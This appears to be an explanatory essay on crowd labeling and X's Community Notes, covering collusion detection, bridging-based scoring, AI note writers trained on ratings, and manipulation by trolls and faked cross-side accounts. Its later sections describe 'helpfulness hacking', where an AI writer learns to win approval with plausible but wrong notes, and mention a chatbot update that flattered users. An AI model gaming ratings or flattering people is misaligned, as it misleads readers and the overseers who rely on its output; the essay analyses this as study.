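Rare labels weaken the scheme further. If 90% of messages are safe, two honest workers who are 80% accurate earn only 0.06 per task, because people who mostly say "safe" would often agree anyway. Two workers who copy a model that calls 90% of messages safe earn 0.18. The client has to raise payments a great deal to make careful work worthwhile, which also makes copying more attractive.

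### Occasional trusted checks

If all the workers coordinate to give the same answers, a program that estimates reliability from agreement rates them all as fully reliable. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, state that collusion is impossible to detect without knowing some of the true answers. They therefore let the program that sets workers' pay buy a trusted check when one seems necessary.

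The program works in rounds. In each round, it estimates each worker's accuracy from the answers, using a method similar to Dawid and Skene's, and sets each worker's pay for the next batch. It learns a pay policy by trial and error, and its reward is the accuracy of the labels minus a penalty for spending. A check reveals the workers' true accuracy but adds to the cost of the round. If it adds 20%, for example, checking one round in ten raises the total cost by about 2%.

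The program has no separate action for requesting a check, so Dong and colleagues trigger one when it is about to cut pay to the minimum for more than a certain share of the crowd, which they take as a sign that it is uncertain. They also make the program relearn more often from rounds in which its estimates suddenly changed, because collusion tends to start abruptly.

They tested this on four collections of real labels, such as judgements of whether a film review was positive, but simulated the workers' decisions about effort and collusion. On the film reviews, the program did about as well with occasional checks as with a check in every round. On bird pictures, it still worked when workers colluded at most once every 150 rounds, but did worse when they colluded more often.

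The simulated workers stopped colluding only if the program cut every participant's pay to the minimum. That works on people who want money, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that pay has limited effect on workers who want to do damage, such as the contractor who picked the worst replies.

Copying from chatbots also differs from the pattern they studied. It probably spreads gradually and then persists, so there may be no sudden change for the program to detect. A trusted check would still expose a model that is often wrong, but if the model is usually right, the check would show high accuracy and the program would keep paying for its answers.

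### Bad work from badly treated workers

Clients and vendors also cause bad advice. Suppose a task pays 30 cents and takes six minutes to do properly. A careful worker earns $3 an hour, and one who needs $9 an hour has to finish each task in two minutes. Kauffman, who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job after an illness, writes that the work was typically underpaid and that she had no meaningful choice about accepting it.

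On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejected an answer didn't have to pay for it. *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (2017) explains that the rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other clients used to decide who could take their tasks. Suppose clients require a 98% approval rate, and a worker has 490 approvals out of 500. If a client wrongly rejects ten more answers, the rate falls to 96%, and the worker needs 490 approvals in a row to get back to 98%. Those approvals have to come from clients with lower requirements, who may well pay less.

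A worker in that position has good reason to avoid difficult tasks and to give the answer the client seems to expect. If the client approves only answers that match the majority's, a worker who recognises an insult that the others have missed is better off labelling the message safe. The client then sees high agreement but loses the independent judgments that were the reason for asking several people.

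Unclear instructions have a similar effect. Two conscientious people who understand "helpful" differently will disagree, and a program that estimates reliability may count one of them as careless. US data workers' complaints in the Communications Workers of America's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* include unclear standards of evaluation, inadequate training, time pressure, low wages and unpaid training time. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and recommends practices meant to improve both their treatment and the quality of the data.

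Higher pay would probably help people who rush because they can't afford to work more slowly. It would not remove the temptation to cheat, since a copied answer also earns more when the task pays more. A former contributor to Scale AI's project for Google recalled that people "made so much money". One contractor who lost a job on an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

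Stricter checks put more honest people under suspicion. Tests that wrongly flag 2.4% of humans would flag 240 out of ten thousand honest contractors. Keeping the signs of cheating secret makes the checks harder to evade, but it also means that an honest contractor who is flagged for writing quickly and using many dashes may never learn what to explain.

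## Community Notes: AI writers trained on ratings from opposed groups

Paying annotators to agree with each other stops working when they can all copy the same chatbot. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), also relies on agreement. Volunteers using aliases write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Twitter began the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta and TikTok later adopted similar ones. Since September 2025, language models have written notes too, and X has trained one of them on the volunteers' ratings.

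### How a note gets its score

A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The scoring program tries to predict each rating with the formula

rating of note n by user u ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more or less generous this user is than the rest. The user's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, its appeal after allowing for generosity and slant. Ranking by such a score is called bridging-based ranking.

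The program works out the viewpoints from the ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. It chooses all the numbers together so that its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the results with separate data on political positions in 13 countries and found that the program captures the main political divide well.

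Suppose μ is 0.17, the value Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) got in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* when they ran the program on X's real data. Suppose also that all raters are equally generous, so i_u is 0, and that each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Two notes have ten ratings each, eight of them "helpful".

| | "Helpful" from viewpoint +1 | "Helpful" from viewpoint −1 | Slant f_n | Score i_n |
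|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.63 |

For note A, 0.17 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 and 0.17 + i_n − f_n must equal 0, so the score is 0.33. For note B, the average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so there is no slant and the score is 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63. A simple vote would have tied the two notes. Eighty more favorable ratings from the +1 side would not raise note A's score, because that side's average is already 1.

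The real program also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. It therefore tends to attribute praise to slant where possible, and both scores in the example would be slightly lower.

In the mid-2025 version that Truong and colleagues tested, the basic rule is to show a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A meets neither condition. A note also needs about ten ratings before it can become "Helpful" and about five before it can become "Not Helpful". Until then, or if raters never reach a consensus, its status is "Needs More Ratings".

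### Earning and losing standing

Twitter announced in 2022 that contributors needed a verified phone number, six months on the site and no recent rule violations. Contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero, which rises when their ratings match a note's final status of Helpful or Not Helpful. Once it reaches five, they can write notes. Contributors whose notes repeatedly end up Not Helpful lose points and can temporarily lose the ability to write.

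A separate filter in the scoring program ignores all of a person's ratings if fewer than two thirds of them match the notes' eventual status. Both rules reward people for predicting the outcome. This usually rewards honest rating, but not when someone has noticed an error that the others missed.

After adjusting for raters' viewpoints, the program gives equal weight to everyone who passes the filter. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving better raters more weight, so that notes need fewer ratings and are harder to manipulate.

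### A reward for bridging

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. They also proposed training the writers on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The program would combine these predictions into an expected i_n, and tuning would make the writers more likely to produce drafts with a high expected i_n.

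This method differs from ordinary preference tuning in that middle step. A reward equal to the average rating would be 0.8 for both notes in the example. The bridging score is nearly twice as high for note B as for note A, so a learning agent gains little by pleasing only one group.

Soon afterwards, on 1 July 2025, X announced that it was opening the system to AI writers. PC Gamer quotes the announcement: "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." X admitted the first writer on 2 September. One of the early writers, from a small outside team, produced the first AI note that raters approved, according to nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note*.

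The staff who run Community Notes describe the rules for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A new AI writer first submits 50 notes for automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. Enough must also score well with a model trained on past ratings and outcomes to predict whether people will find a note helpful. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true, and the link check only confirms that the page loads.

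After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A writer that improves from 9% to 12% can go from 43 notes a day to 110, so even an AI writer not trained on ratings has to please the raters to have much influence.

### X's own writer takes over

By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the admission process and 32 had published notes. The Community Writer, a program that X built and whose code it has published, produced far more notes than the rest. Two language models draft its notes, and one of them had extra training on what people had found helpful in the past. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and one compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources to check that pictures match. In four weeks the program drafted notes about 240,000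 times and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated Helpful.

It also uses another model that checks every minute how raters from each side have responded and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time. In June the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones while using 22% of the ratings.

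Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers probably account for most of the rise, but X also changed the system in other ways. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes. When a contributor requests a note, AI now writes a draft, and the system revises it as people rate it and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

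For months, outsiders did not know who ran the busiest AI accounts. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight of them wrote half of all visible notes in early May 2026. In October, DiResta (2026) revealed in *Briefing* that most of the output came from X itself. X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all Helpful notes.

These figures suggest that people now write fewer successful notes than they did until September 2025, when they wrote all of them. If the total is now 1.86 times its old level and X's accounts write 55% of it, everyone else together writes 0.84 times the old total. Li and colleagues had worried that AI would discourage human writers, though the decline may have other causes. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that contributors were leaving sooner even before AI writers arrived. Of those who wrote their first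 note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

Miller and colleagues see human and AI writers as complementary. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note from a person and 30% had none from an AI. They interpret the 42% as cases where people saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not write another. Some people may have arrived too late, since the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note.

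Whether AI writes better notes than people depends on how success is measured. The R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* summarises a study of 423,915 notes. The Columbia Journalism Review found that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, with large differences between bots. DiResta puts the success rate of X's accounts at about 9% when deleted notes count as failures, which is similar to that of other good bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. AI writers also choose from posts on which users have asked for help, so their notes are more likely to succeed than notes on posts picked at random.

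### Most notes never appear

According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, only 8.3% of proposed notes were rated Helpful between January 2021 and January 2025, and those took 26 hours on average to appear. By then, most people who will see a post have seen it. The delay matters because notes seem to work once they are visible. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

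AI has made the first step faster. A tenth of the posts in the largest list open to AI writers appear there within nine minutes of publication, though the median is about three hours. But notes still have to wait for ratings, and there are too few raters. DiResta reports that 88% of notes have the status Needs More Ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years. In June 2026, more than half of these notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few for any note to become Helpful.

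### How many raters it takes to sink a note

Truong and colleagues tested the open-source scoring program in simulations with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with about as many ratings per rater and per note as on X. Even when every rater was honest, the program failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes under favourable conditions, and more when raters differed widely in generosity.

They then added trolls who marked down notes they knew to be good and otherwise rated normally. When about 12% of raters always did this, no helpful note got through. The filter removed most of the trolls when there were few of them. Above 12%, the trolls changed so many outcomes that their own ratings began to match the notes' status, and the filter no longer detected them. In the experiments on estimating whom to trust, trolls usually needed a majority to do this. They probably need far fewer here because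 a good note has to reach a fixed threshold, and a modest number of low ratings can push it below that.

In a simulation where raters differed only in generosity and position on a single political dimension, trolls who attacked only notes of one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them. As little as 5% was enough when the honest raters were polarised and biased in which notes they chose to rate. Notes with the opposite slant appeared as usual. X had about 1.15 million raters by June 2025, so suppressing one side's notes across the platform would take some 58,000 accounts even at 5%.

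Blocking a single note takes far fewer ratings. If three of five raters on each side like a note, it scores 0.43, and one more "not helpful" rating lowers it to 0.38. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's program on real ratings with different sets of raters, and found that a note's visibility often depends on a few dozen very active people, who are more polarised than contributors in general.

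People have tried this on purpose. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after somebody proposed it. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to mark the note as not helpful, and about a day later it lost its status. Notes sometimes lose their status without any campaign, so this case alone is weak evidence that the appeal worked, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

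The Community Writer may have made such attacks easier. It deletes a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, and the rating form identifies AI notes. A group with accounts on both sides might get a note deleted by rating it quickly, before most volunteers have seen it.

### Faking agreement

Promoting a bad note is harder because extra votes from its natural supporters have no effect, but votes from the other side can raise its score a lot. If one more account with a viewpoint of −1 rates note A helpful, that side's average rises from 0 to one third, the slant falls to 0.33, and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.50, which is enough for the note to be shown.

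A troll can get such an account by rating other notes the way the opposing side does for a few months. This takes little effort, since most of those ratings can be sincere or copied from others on that side. One dishonest rating among two hundred hardly moves the account's viewpoint, and the filter allows mismatches on up to a third of ratings. One person with many accounts could therefore supply the ratings from both sides that count as agreement. Truong and colleagues simulated only trolls who marked notes down, so their results don't show how many such accounts this attack would take on X.

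X publishes both the scoring code and the ratings, which lets attackers test their methods in advance but also lets outsiders audit the system, as most of the studies here did. Jay Baxter, one of the designers, said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that this openness is one reason they could not simply add up votes. Li and colleagues recommend checking that each account belongs to a different person, limiting any one account's influence and looking for accounts that act together, and they say Community Notes systems already do some of this. These measures work better against thousands of new accounts than against five accounts run by someone patient. An auditor could also notice a large campaign if they had an independent way to tell which notes were its targets, because in the simulation the share of targeted notes that X would have published fell from about 20% to 1%.

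### When one side will not agree

The rule also hides some true notes. If everyone at +1 finds a correction helpful but only one in ten at −1 does, the correction scores 0.38 and stays hidden, however good its sources are.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes how influential accounts used a screenshot of vote totals that the Associated Press was still updating to claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim. Both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who analysed 1.9 million notes, conclude that the system's design leads it to moderate polarising content too little, and they see this as a risk to elections. The research group ISD found that less than half of about 27,000 notes dealt with hard news.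 This is weaker evidence, because it does not show how many of the posts that needed notes were about hard news.

The designers accept that some posts will go without a note because they want people to trust the notes that do appear. Li and colleagues argue that many people distrust professional fact-checkers, and that a note carries weight with them because people from their own side approved it. A lower bar for agreement would bring back that distrust. This is a fair defence of showing only agreed notes, but a reader who sees a false claim about an election with no note under it still can't tell whether raters rejected a correction, split over it or never saw one.

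AI writers are unlikely to fill the gap and may widen it. A note that collects ten ratings without a consensus lowers its writer's hit rate, but a note that hardly anyone rates mostly does not, so the quota especially discourages writers from taking on divisive subjects. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will get a Helpful note and skips most of the others. In the largest list, it skipped 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which a person's note later succeeded. If corrections about vote counting keep failing, a model trained on those failures will learn to skip posts about it.

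### Helpful or accurate

The best evidence that approved notes are true predates the AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that 93% cited sources of high or moderate quality. Only 1.4% of the notes in that period mentioned the vaccines, so these findings may not hold for other subjects. They also do not carry over to writers trained to win approval. Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer by ratings, views and speed, and report no independent check of whether its notes are true.

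Li and colleagues warn that an AI writer may learn to sound neutral and well sourced whether or not it is right, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A strong writer can assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim. Raters from opposed groups would not reward a note for flattering one side, as ChatGPT's April 2025 update flattered individual users, but they would reward a note with a mistake that neither side notices. The Community Writer repeatedly selects for approval, because it trains a model on past approval, keeps the drafts most likely to be approved and deletes notes that are doing badly. Even if each step favours accurate notes on the whole, the errors that survive will tend to be ones that raters can't see.

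Li and colleagues expect an AI writer trained to maximise its predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding it for notes that differ from what has worked before. That might produce better explanations, but a novel note isn't necessarily more accurate.

They propose to reduce inaccuracy by helping the raters. One AI would argue against a note, checking whether it misrepresents its sources and searching for evidence against it, and another would defend it. A volunteer could then judge the argument without doing the research. X's screenshot check already does a small part of this for pictures. The debate would be most useful if the critic came from a different developer than the writer, because two copies of one model may miss the same mistake. But judging debates would take more of the volunteers' time, and they already have too little for most notes to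 get ten ratings.
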